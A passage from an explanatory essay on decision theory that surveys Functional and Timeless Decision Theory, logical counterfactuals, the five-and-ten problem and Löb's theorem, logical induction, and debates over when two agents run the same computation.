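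Topper also simulated Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, using prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 points and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents can expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 points per round, and CDT agents 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT quickly took over the population, even when every agent started with CDT. But this result depends on counting every round. If Topper had scored only the rounds in which both boxes were full, CDT agents would have averaged 11,000 points and FDT agents 10,000. Topper therefore used the test that Schwarz rejects, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer that test to Schwarz's.

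In a third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. In the first round the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. Topper admits that his CDT agents are "perhaps rather shallow", because he programmed them to ignore one another when they estimated the average. CDT doesn't require this, since a CDT agent can expect others like her to guess as she does while denying that her guess influences theirs. If both groups had taken everyone into account, they could have guessed 20 and been right.

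### A theorem about personal decision theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Arvid Sjölander proposes a formal measure of how well a decision theory performs. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow a theory d, for example through education. The theory's score is E(U(d)), the average utility that people would then receive.

Sjölander also introduces his own theory, personal decision theory (PDT). He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. A PDT agent instead chooses the act she expects to have the best effect on *her*. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, and everyone gets 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and average 0.6, but if they follow PDT and know which group they belong to, they average 1.

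He proves that no theory scores higher than PDT if two assumptions hold. The first is that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct. For PDT, this means every agent knows exactly what she would get from each act. The second is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because under these assumptions every PDT agent picks the act that gives her the most, and nobody can do better than that.

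PDT is a personalised form of CDT, not a version of TDT. A PDT agent intervenes on her own act and leaves any prediction of it unchanged, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander's second assumption fails there if the predictor responds to the agent's decision theory, because the theory then affects both her choice and what is in the box. His theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases Yudkowsky devised TDT to handle.

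For Newcomb's problem he compares the scores directly. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher than EDT only if

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age, sex and education, which don't change with the agent's theory, Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 more. If her predictions change with the theory and are right 99% of the time either way, Δ is 0.98 and EDT scores $979,000 more. Sjölander doesn't discuss TDT. But if theories that recommend the same act also lead to the same predictions, as he assumes, TDT would score the same as EDT wherever it also recommends taking one box.

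Comparisons like these can settle factual disputes, such as how accurate a predictor must be before one-boxers end up richer or whether a group of conditional cooperators can spread, but not which change we should imagine when we ask whether a choice was rational. With the predictor who follows changes of theory, switching a population from CDT to a one-boxing theory raises the average payoff by $979,000. Changing one person's act to one-boxing, while her theory and the prediction stay the same, lowers her payoff by $1,000. Both figures come from the same causal diagram, and a causal theorist can accept the first and still insist that only the second matters to what the agent should do.

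## What would follow if a computation gave a different output?

Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to imagine her decision function giving a different output, although a deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If Andy's computation outputs "one box", it cannot output "two boxes", just as 6,288 + 1,048 cannot equal 7,337. A statement about what would be true if it did output "two boxes" is a *logical counterfactual*. Nobody has a satisfactory account of such statements, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

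### A supposition that contradicts logic

Classical logic does not settle what would follow if a computation gave a different output, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that Andy's computation outputs "one box" and also that it does not. The first supposition implies that either it outputs "one box" or box B is full. The second rules out the first option, so box B must be full. The same steps can prove that box B is empty. Logic alone therefore gives Andy no reason to prefer "if I took both boxes, box B would be empty" to "if I took both boxes, box B would be full".

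People treat some of these statements as better than others. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein mention the question of whether P equals NP, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems sensible to say that much of the internet's encryption would fail if P equaled NP, and it would still seem sensible after a proof that P and NP differ.

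Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operator, called "true", that would take a mathematical statement and return the probability of everything else if that statement were true. They could not see how to define it, so they instead give the agent a ready-made diagram of what depends on the output of her function. They call working out such diagrams from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned a different output.

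Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent cannot avoid the contradiction by supposing that she had used a different decision function. The predictor examined the function she really uses. To keep the prediction and the act matched, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts it as if it behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". This supposition is consistent, since such agents are possible. It works well enough when a predictor examines the agent in front of her. In the twin dilemma, however, the agent also needs to know whether the twin would have been that kind of agent, which doesn't follow from the supposition.

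### Diagrams of what depends on an algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of making the idea precise. One uses a diagram like Yudkowsky's for the calculators, with a node for the output of each algorithm. But a description of the world as transistors or atoms contains no such nodes. To draw the diagram, someone has to recognise that two physical processes carry out the same algorithm, even if one program is in an unfamiliar language or its author has disguised it.

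Finding every exact copy would still not be enough. Suppose that the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The agent's options are then worth

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

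Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so it should cooperate. The opponent's program is not a copy of the agent's, though. A diagram that links only exact copies would leave the opponent's act fixed, and defecting would then look better by 1. The right diagram has one arrow to the opponent's act from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness.

A person can draw that diagram because the opponent's rule mentions the agent. Drawing it is harder when the opponent's program never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it, or relies on a rough model of the agent's behavior. Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for how far a change in one algorithm's output should spread to other algorithms.

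### Searching for proofs

Their other attempt treats the world as a program that contains the agent, instead of using a diagram. A proof about what this program returns therefore accounts for every copy of the agent. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that one of its acts leads to that outcome. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

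Suppose the agent plays the same game against an exact twin. The best outcome, 3, requires the twins to act differently, so the agent finds no proof that either act leads to it. It then looks for a proof that an act leads to 2. Because the world runs the same program for both players, the agent can prove "if my program outputs 'cooperate', I get 2" without being told which player is its twin, so it cooperates.

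The method needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein allow this because they want to define a good choice, not write a practical program. The method also works only when outcomes follow with certainty, and even then it can recommend the wrong act. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low earn 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the method to find the best act for a program that always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that this program does not output Med. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so arithmetic also proves "if the program outputs Med, it earns 3". If the search considers Med before High, the method recommends Med.

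Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that this error does not arise when the search is choosing an act for itself. If arithmetic could prove that the search never picks some act, it would also prove that this act leads to the best outcome on the list. The search looks for the best outcome first, so it would pick either that act or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. If arithmetic is consistent, the search cannot pick the act it provably never picks, so it must pick one that really does lead to the best outcome. The result therefore depends on the order of the search.

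### Taking $5 when $10 is on offer

In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses in detail, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program, which spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If the program finds one in which x is greater than y, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

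The agent might not take the $10, even though it seems that no sensible proof could put x above y. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof.
2. Since $5 is more than nothing, the agent takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
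4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is an "if" statement with a false first half, and is also true.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the agent's program and the rules of the game.

The conclusion now follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a set of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Axioms can therefore guarantee that a statement is true if proved only when they already prove that statement. Step 5 establishes the if-then statement for P, so there is a proof of P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

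Further thought would not correct the mistake, because the proof is valid and P is true. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof "spurious". Taking the $10 looks bad only because the agent does not take it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent that always obeys proofs about its own actions could be led to take any action this way, whether it finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

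The example is slightly contrived, since the agent takes the $10 only if its search fails. An agent that searched for the shortest proofs first and acted on whatever comparison it found would take the $10 here, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they get barely any longer when the world is harder to predict. In a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the agent might find the spurious proof first.

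### Repairs and their costs

An agent can protect itself from spurious proofs by defying any proof about what it will do. If it finds a proof that it will take one bill, it takes the other. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *issue with the 5 10 problem* calls this the "chicken rule". Suppose the agent could prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". Together these prove that it will not take the $10. On finding that proof, the agent would take the $10, so its axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, the agent will never find the spurious proof.

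The drawback is that the agent must be prepared to do something foolish, such as taking the $5 because it has proved that it will take the $10, and must rely on never having to do so. Also, no one could give the agent an accurate prediction of its own choice, because it would do the opposite.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses another repair, which leaves the agent's source code out of the axioms it uses to find proofs. Step 5 then fails because the axioms no longer determine what the agent will do. However, one participant observed that this restores a clean barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent would presumably also have trouble proving that a twin runs the same code.

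The post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should reason about other agents constructed for the purpose. A program built to take the $10 gets $10, and nobody can conclude that the act was wise just because a wise agent chose it. This works for the choice between the two bills, but in Newcomb's problem it has the same problem as imagining a different decision function, because the predictor examined the real agent, not the constructed one.

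Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it will take the $10, it assigns a probability of zero to taking the $5, and the formula for a probability conditional on taking the $5 divides zero by zero. With a little uncertainty, the formula gives an answer, but not necessarily a sensible one, as in the cosmic ray problem. The agent can gather real evidence by occasionally trying each act at random, as long as it cannot foresee when it will do so. This is called epsilon-exploration, and over many similar games it can correct false beliefs about acts the agent would otherwise never perform.

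An unpredictable act can have a different result from the same act done as a policy. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that sometimes acts at random and is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might excuse it as a single lapse. If the agent concluded that stealing is beneficial and made it a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and would not hire it.

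### An agent that can work out the prediction

More computing power can also hurt an agent. Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor. The agent works out whether box B is full and treats the answer as a settled fact. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can foresee this simple reasoning, so it leaves box B empty.

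The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of Newcomb's problem, which gives the agent and the predictor different advantages. One can search through proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, while the other can search only up to a fixed length but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. The predictor fills box B only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

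| | Agent has the stronger axioms, predictor has the longer search | Agent has the longer search, predictor has the stronger axioms |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can prove | The predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box | What the predictor has done |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's search is short enough for the predictor to follow in full. If the agent takes one box, there is a step-by-step proof in Peano arithmetic that it does. The agent's stronger axioms let it prove this conditional, so it proves that taking one box earns $1,000,000.

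In the second case, the agent can trace the predictor's steps instead. If the predictor had filled the box, the agent would prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If the predictor had left it empty, the agent would prove that taking both earns $1,000. The agent takes both either way, and the predictor has a short proof of this.

One commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be right in the second case, because the agent's axioms cannot rule out that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. He still found it worrying that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" rather than "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". An FDT agent whose diagram linked the prediction to its own output would let the prediction vary with that output, even after working out what the prediction was. The search for proofs was supposed to make such a diagram unnecessary, but here it fails to preserve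 the link between prediction and output.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a related game, also devised by Slepnev, between a person and a program that can simulate the person completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person knows only that the program is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The program predicts this, so its best choice is to write 1.

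The program would do better if it settled on a number before working out what the person will write. This resembles UDT's refusal to update on observations, but here the agent would have to ignore the results of its own calculations. It would also have to decide how much to calculate before committing. If it stops too early, it may not understand the problem well enough to choose a good plan. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar objection to UDT in general. The advice to follow an earlier self's best plan assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation, but real agents think of new possibilities as they go.

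### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, lets agents assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and improve those probabilities with further computation. The method works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true. The prices serve as probabilities, and no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

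This solves much of the problem of belief that Yudkowsky raised with the two calculators, but it does not give an agent a way to work out what would follow from an output that its computation does not have. Garrabrant explains one reason in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, using a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the market predicts that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the market, so it takes the $5. Traders who bet on what would happen if the agent took the $10 then get their money back. Since nobody loses money on the false prediction, the market need not correct it, and the agent may keep taking the $5.

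Random exploration would make those bets count, but it creates trouble when a predictor is involved. The post *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* models the agent that outthinks its predictor by letting the market at an earlier stage make the prediction. If q is the probability that the earlier market gave to one-boxing, the agent receives

q × $1,000,000, plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes

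Suppose that the agent nearly always takes one box, so q is close to 1. When it randomly explores by taking both boxes, the earlier market has not predicted this, and the agent gets about $1,001,000. It therefore learns to take both boxes. Once it nearly always does so, q falls towards 0 and it receives about $1,000, but a random choice of one box now earns almost nothing. The agent has no reason to switch back, so exploration has led it to behave like a CDT agent. The post proposes to avoid this by combining the later market's information with the earlier market's estimates of what follows from each act, but its author later added a note saying that the article has major flaws.

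Garrabrant also conjectured that proof length could separate good logical counterfactuals from spurious ones. Roughly, an agent could trust a proof that an act leads to an outcome if it had no comparably short proof that it will not perform the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent for which this test fails. The agent would perform a certain act, and earn nothing, if its axioms were inconsistent. The axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the agent will not perform the act. The false claim that the act would earn nothing therefore passes the test.

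### How an agent could find out what depends on its output

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares what each decision theory requires an agent to know. A mechanised causal graph is a causal diagram in which every variable has an additional node for the mechanism that determines its probabilities. For a decision, this node is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent would do for each observation. The paper treats FDT as intervening on the decision rule and distinguishes two meanings of that intervention. In a physical diagram of the twin dilemma, the twins' shared source code causes both of their rules, so changing one twin's rule does not change the other's. In a logical diagram, changing the rule means changing how the code behaves wherever it runs.

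| Theory | What the agent does in the diagram | How it could learn the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on its act | Watch similar agents in the same problem |
| CDT | Intervenes on its act | Assign acts to similar agents at random, from outside, so that no predictor can foresee them |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on its decision rule | Watch similar agents whose rules it knows |
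| FDT | Intervenes on its decision rule, in a logical diagram | No known method |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know. An ordinary experiment shows what depends on a program's code, which isn't always the same as what depends on the computation. In the twin dilemma, the problem may look less serious than it is, because programmers could rewrite the twins' shared code and watch both twins change. But if they rewrote the program of a calculator built by humans, an alien calculator on the other side of the universe would go on as before, although FDT treats the two displays as depending on a single output.

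They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute. It gives the same answers as FDT in Newcomb's problem, its transparent-box version and the twin dilemma, and they think the two differ only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking version of the gum problem. The proposal is attractive for an agent that can learn from others, but an agent that already knows its own rule still has to condition on rules it gives zero probability. Like the evidential version of TDT, it might also give up $1,000 to receive good news about an unproved conjecture.

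Vanessa Kosoy has approached these problems through learning theory. In infra-Bayesianism, which she helped develop, an agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Her approach also uses regret bounds, which limit how far a learner's results can fall short of the best available policy. In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she said that infra-Bayesianism leads to behaviour roughly equivalent to FDT in problems like Newcomb's. If this holds widely enough, an agent could learn to act as FDT recommends without first solving the problem of logical counterfactuals.

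Sjölander's more recent personal decision theory, from *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes explicit that these "what if" judgements belong to the agent. But it starts from the agent's own model of what each act would bring her, and does not explain how to build such a model for the outputs of computations.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Soares and Fallenstein take seriously the possibility that nobody has found the right account because there isn't one. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it output something else, and what would then happen to other mathematical statements, but they are not sure that these questions mean anything. It is hard to say what would have happened if a program that always outputs Low had "chosen" High, and they wonder whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

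*Embedded Agency* suggests why the answers nevertheless seem obvious to people who write about decision problems. They describe a world with a gap in it and consider different agents that might fill the gap. Each agent produces a definite result, so nothing impossible happens. The agent inside the problem has no such view of itself. On this account, "correct" counterfactuals may be an illusion created by how people set up the problems. But that would not explain why people have no trouble taking the $10. A person who is certain to take it may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, yet she can still see that doing so would leave her with less money.

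Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT is in a similar position. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, just as her decision function can return only one output. They argue that any principled objection to the idea that she controls the output would apply equally to the idea that she controls the act. Causal theorists also disagree about what to hold fixed. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* discusses Cian Dorr's view that, in a deterministic world, the distant past would have been different if we had acted differently. A causal theorist who accepts this can avoid some of Ahmed's counterexamples, but only by relying on non-causal dependence, which Ahmed objects to.

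CDT's diagrams also need to simplify. They represent an act as a single node, although a real computer's act comes from a vast number of transistors. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a computer that might overheat, where some acts require more computation than others. A diagram that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the risk of overheating.

These comparisons are a good answer to someone who rejects FDT only because it asks agents to imagine the impossible. They do less to show that FDT is as easy to apply as CDT. Pearl explained how to work out causal diagrams from observations and experiments, and a doctor can use a randomised trial to find out what a drug does without deciding what it means to say that a patient could have acted otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their equation has "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, because they have no comparable method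 for finding out what depends on the output of a computation.

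## When do two agents run the same computation?

For exact copies, part of this difficulty goes away. Andy and his simulation run the same program from the same starting state, so we can tell that their outputs must match without a theory of similarity. But most agents who think alike are not copies. Suppose that Ann and Ben, who have never met, play the prisoner's dilemma for the same sums as the twins. They have nothing in common except that both have read the same book on decision theory and accepted its advice. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* extends TDT's rule to every other computation that depends on Ann's, but gives no test for whether Ben's reasoning is one of them.

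### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *What Program Are You?* (2009) that such questions have no single answer, because "there is no unique program that corresponds to any physical object". Any object can be described as a program running on some data, but we can draw the line between the two in many places. At one extreme, everything in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in how their particles are arranged. At the other, every distinct physical state is a separate program with no data. Under TDT, Ann might have to choose as if she controlled every object in the universe, or only her own body at this moment, depending on where we draw the line.

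Even two less extreme descriptions of Ann lead to different advice. On the broad description, she is applying the book's rule to a table of payoffs, and so is Ben. On the narrow one, her computation includes her memories, her moods and her habits of thought, which Ben does not share. If p is the probability that Ben cooperates when his choice does not depend on hers, her options are worth:

| What Ann takes her computation to be | Cooperate | Defect | Advice |
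|---|---|---|---|
| The book's rule, applied to the payoffs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperate |
| Her whole way of thinking, applied to the payoffs | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Defect |

The one-in-a-thousand threshold for players who may not be twins does not help Ann, because she could know everything about both brains and still have to choose a description.

Wei Dai suggested treating the split between program and data as an input to the theory, just as other theories take an agent's utilities and initial probabilities as given. He thought the split was obvious in most decision problems, though another participant found it far from obvious in his own case. Someone pointed out that CDT also needs a boundary for the agent, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma could identify with both players and choose among all four pairs of acts. But a causal theorist can at least point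 to the body that the player's decision moves.

Yudkowsky denied that an agent has to choose a description. His formula refers only to itself, so the agent only has to work out what follows if the formula has a certain output. He compared this to seeing a calculator show 6 after someone types 3 + 3. An observer can treat the display as a fact about 3 + 3, as a fact about a certain arrangement of transistors, or as a sign that 3 + 3 is even. She may learn something different about another calculator from each, but her conclusions will not conflict if her reasoning is sound.

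Yudkowsky asked for a case in which the description would matter to someone who could draw any mathematical inference. Dai offered a prisoner's dilemma between players whose programs are almost identical. Yudkowsky replied that an outsider who knew parts of both programs, and then learned what one player had chosen, would face the same question about the other player. He concluded that the problem is a general one in reasoning about logic and is not specific to TDT.

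This improves on Hanson's question, because Ann can now ask what follows about Ben instead of what she is. However, the outsider has an easier task than Ann. He can use any evidence that links the players, such as a shared schoolteacher, while Ann must ignore links that do not pass through the output she imagines changing. Yudkowsky also assumed that the agent carries out his formula exactly. He did not know whether an agent who can only approximate it should reason about the formula or about her approximation. Ann and Ben face this problem because they follow the book imperfectly and make different mistakes.

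The size of a group of similar agents also matters. If Ann's opponent is drawn at random from a large population, defecting is better for her when fewer than one person in a thousand runs her computation. Yudkowsky noted in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that a small group might therefore gain by defecting where a large group would not. But an agent cannot leave a large group on purpose, for instance by basing her choice on random noise, because the other members would see the same advantage and do the same.

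### Does physics fix what a process computes?

Hanson objected that one object runs many programs. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by MacAskill, argues that there is also no fact about whether two objects run the same one. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 2 + 3, our calculator displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, which is a different function. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which reading is right. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends taking one box on one reading of a predictor's simulation and two boxes on another. *Functional Decision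 Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, repeats the calculator example.

One reader answered that the choice of interpretation makes no difference. Suppose the simulation reports its decisions in French. The agent can compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", and the first pair is better for her. Similarly, anyone who sees 5 on our calculator knows that the foreign one shows −5, whatever the sign means. This answers the calculator example well, because an agent needs only a dependable link between two outputs, and renaming an output does not break it.

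MacAskill has a harder example. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if somebody can match its states to the algorithm's. With enough freedom in the matching, some part of the US economy might turn out to run an FDT agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not allow this, and he called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one. He thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. That is a reason to look for an account, but it does not show that one exists. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of FDT will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

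*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, tries to do without one. Let f be the rule that takes the agent's inputs to her outputs, and g the corresponding rule for some other process. The two match if there is a way r of renaming inputs and a way t of renaming outputs such that

g(r(x)) = t(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter. For the calculators, r changes nothing and t reverses the sign. The agent pays attention to a match only if she can exploit it, which means that she understands both sides and would gain by changing her own outputs. The post's author knows of no such match with the US economy. An agent who finds no exploitable match follows CDT.

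The proposal depends mostly on the requirement that the match be exploitable. In a one-off choice there is only one input, so an agent could match her decision to any coin that has already landed by renaming "heads" as "one box". To exclude the coin, she has to judge that it would have landed the same way whatever she chose. The post applies a similar test to a predictor who reads a gene, where the agent would need to see a case in which the gene changed with her decision. These are judgements about what would have happened, which the proposal was meant to avoid, although people often make them successfully.

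### The line between prediction and mere correlation

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must change suddenly at some arbitrary point. Suppose a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking problem, inclines people to take one box and also puts the money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that somebody inspects the process, sees what it will lead the agent to do, and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill expects an FDT agent to take one box here, because somebody has predicted her choice. But we can imagine a series of less and less capable inspectors, ending with one who has no idea what he is doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change in the inspector would reverse the advice.

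One reply is that FDT treats the two cases alike. In both, the process existed before the agent started to reason and would have been the same if her decision function had returned something else, so she takes both boxes whether or not an inspector is involved. Another reply is that sudden changes in advice are common. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, a traveller should at some point switch to another. In Newcomb's problem, the advantage of taking one box changes smoothly with the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's computation, so her choice hardly matters near the switching point. This answers the worry about sudden jumps, but it does not provide a way to estimate that probability for a half-competent inspector.

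Demski shows how partial dependence might arise even with a very crude predictor. In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor looks only at nationality, and Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take two. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots grew up reading a certain fairy tale, which influences how they reason about the boxes. A Scot who read it should then imagine all these readers changing their choice along with her. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot if most Scots take one box. If the other 90% of Scots are evenly divided, the readers decide the majority, so she should take one box. If the non-readers include 20% of all Scots who take one box and 70% who take two, the readers cannot change the majority, so she should take both.

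*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice may change twice. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases its prediction on her fixed nationality, and one box if it simulates her. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality.

### Drescher's unknown digit of pi

Even when everyone agrees on which computations are running, it can be unclear which of them depend on the agent's computation. Gary Drescher raised this problem in February 2010 in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for a computation D to depend on the agent's computation C, and Yudkowsky answered that it does if supposing different outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher's example shows that this definition is too broad.

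In his version of the transparent-box problem, the predictor runs two computations. D perfectly simulates the agent to find whether she will take only box B if she sees that it is full. E computes whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks this digit at random from so far along in pi that the agent, though she knows its position, can only assign a 10% chance to its being zero. The predictor fills box B if either the agent would take only box B or the digit is zero, but not both.

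Suppose that the agent sees a full box. If she takes one box, she can infer that the digit is not zero. If she takes both, she can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi therefore depends on her choice. If she badly wants it to be zero, perhaps because she will win a large bet, TDT tells her to take both boxes. Yet she has no influence over pi. If she always takes both boxes when box B is empty, her average results over many games with different digits are:

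| Response to a full box B | Digit is zero | Box B is full | Average from the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10% of games | 90% of games | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | 10% of games | 10% of games | $101,000 |

She wins the bet equally often either way, so she should take one box.

Yudkowsky suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true, and to draw a causal diagram of mathematics itself. He preferred the other, which takes account of how the agent learned that D and E are linked. She learned it by looking at a box, and both computations affected what was in the box:

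D → contents of box B ← E

If she now imagines a different output for her own computation, D and the contents change but the digit stays the same.

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate mathematical facts learned by reasoning from those learned by observation. When a theorem-proving program displays a result, its user both relies on a proof and looks at a screen. The agent could also keep her eyes shut while the predictor told her that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe lead to a full box, which is a purely mathematical result.

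Yudkowsky then described a case in which a truthful predictor tells you that Agent X will make the same choice as you in a prisoner's dilemma, but X is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If the predictor found the match by simulating you and reading the paper, his finding depended on both your choice and the paper. Changing your choice would not change the paper, so you should defect. If instead you can prove that your program and another give the same output, without yet knowing what it is, you can treat the other program's choice as depending on yours. Yudkowsky admitted that this rule looked somewhat ad hoc. One reader objected, as an evidentialist would, that you should cooperate because the only possible outcomes are those in which both players choose alike. Drescher thought that making the rule precise would require solving the whole problem of which facts to hold fixed.

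### Similarity as a matter of degree

An agent can estimate how much its behaviour reveals about that of other agents, without having to decide which of them run the same computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with everything else. Each agent has a single set of beliefs about a universe that includes itself, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents. Most theories of learning instead treat an agent's way of choosing as outside the world it is learning about.

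Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it and its opponent share a design and will choose alike, and that otherwise the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The probability that the opponent cooperates is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% if the agent cooperates, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% if it defects. These probabilities are the same as against Soares and Fallenstein's opponent, who matches the agent 80% of the time, so with their payoffs the agent should cooperate.

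Meulemans and colleagues trace such links to two sources. Agents may come from a shared process, as when several AI systems use the same underlying model or organisms share genes, or they may arrive separately at similar solutions to a similar task. The paper measures the resemblance as mutual information. In one version, this is

length(A) + length(B) − length(A and B together)

where each length is that of the shortest program that produces the thing described. If two agents take 1,000 bits each to describe separately but only 1,200 bits together, they share 800 bits. The idealised agents in the paper give simpler universes a higher initial probability. A universe with similar agents takes less space to describe, so they expect others to resemble them even before they have observed anything.

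This partly answers Hanson, because the agent considers many descriptions of the world without having to pick one. Some arbitrariness remains, since the length of the shortest program depends to a limited extent on the programming language. The bigger difficulty for TDT is that these agents follow EDT. A shared origin is a common cause, like the gene in the gum problem, and a TDT agent holds such causes fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Meulemans and colleagues give a good reason to *expect* similar agents to act alike, but they do not separate links that depend on an agent's reasoning from links that come only from her origins.

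### Telling language models how similar they are

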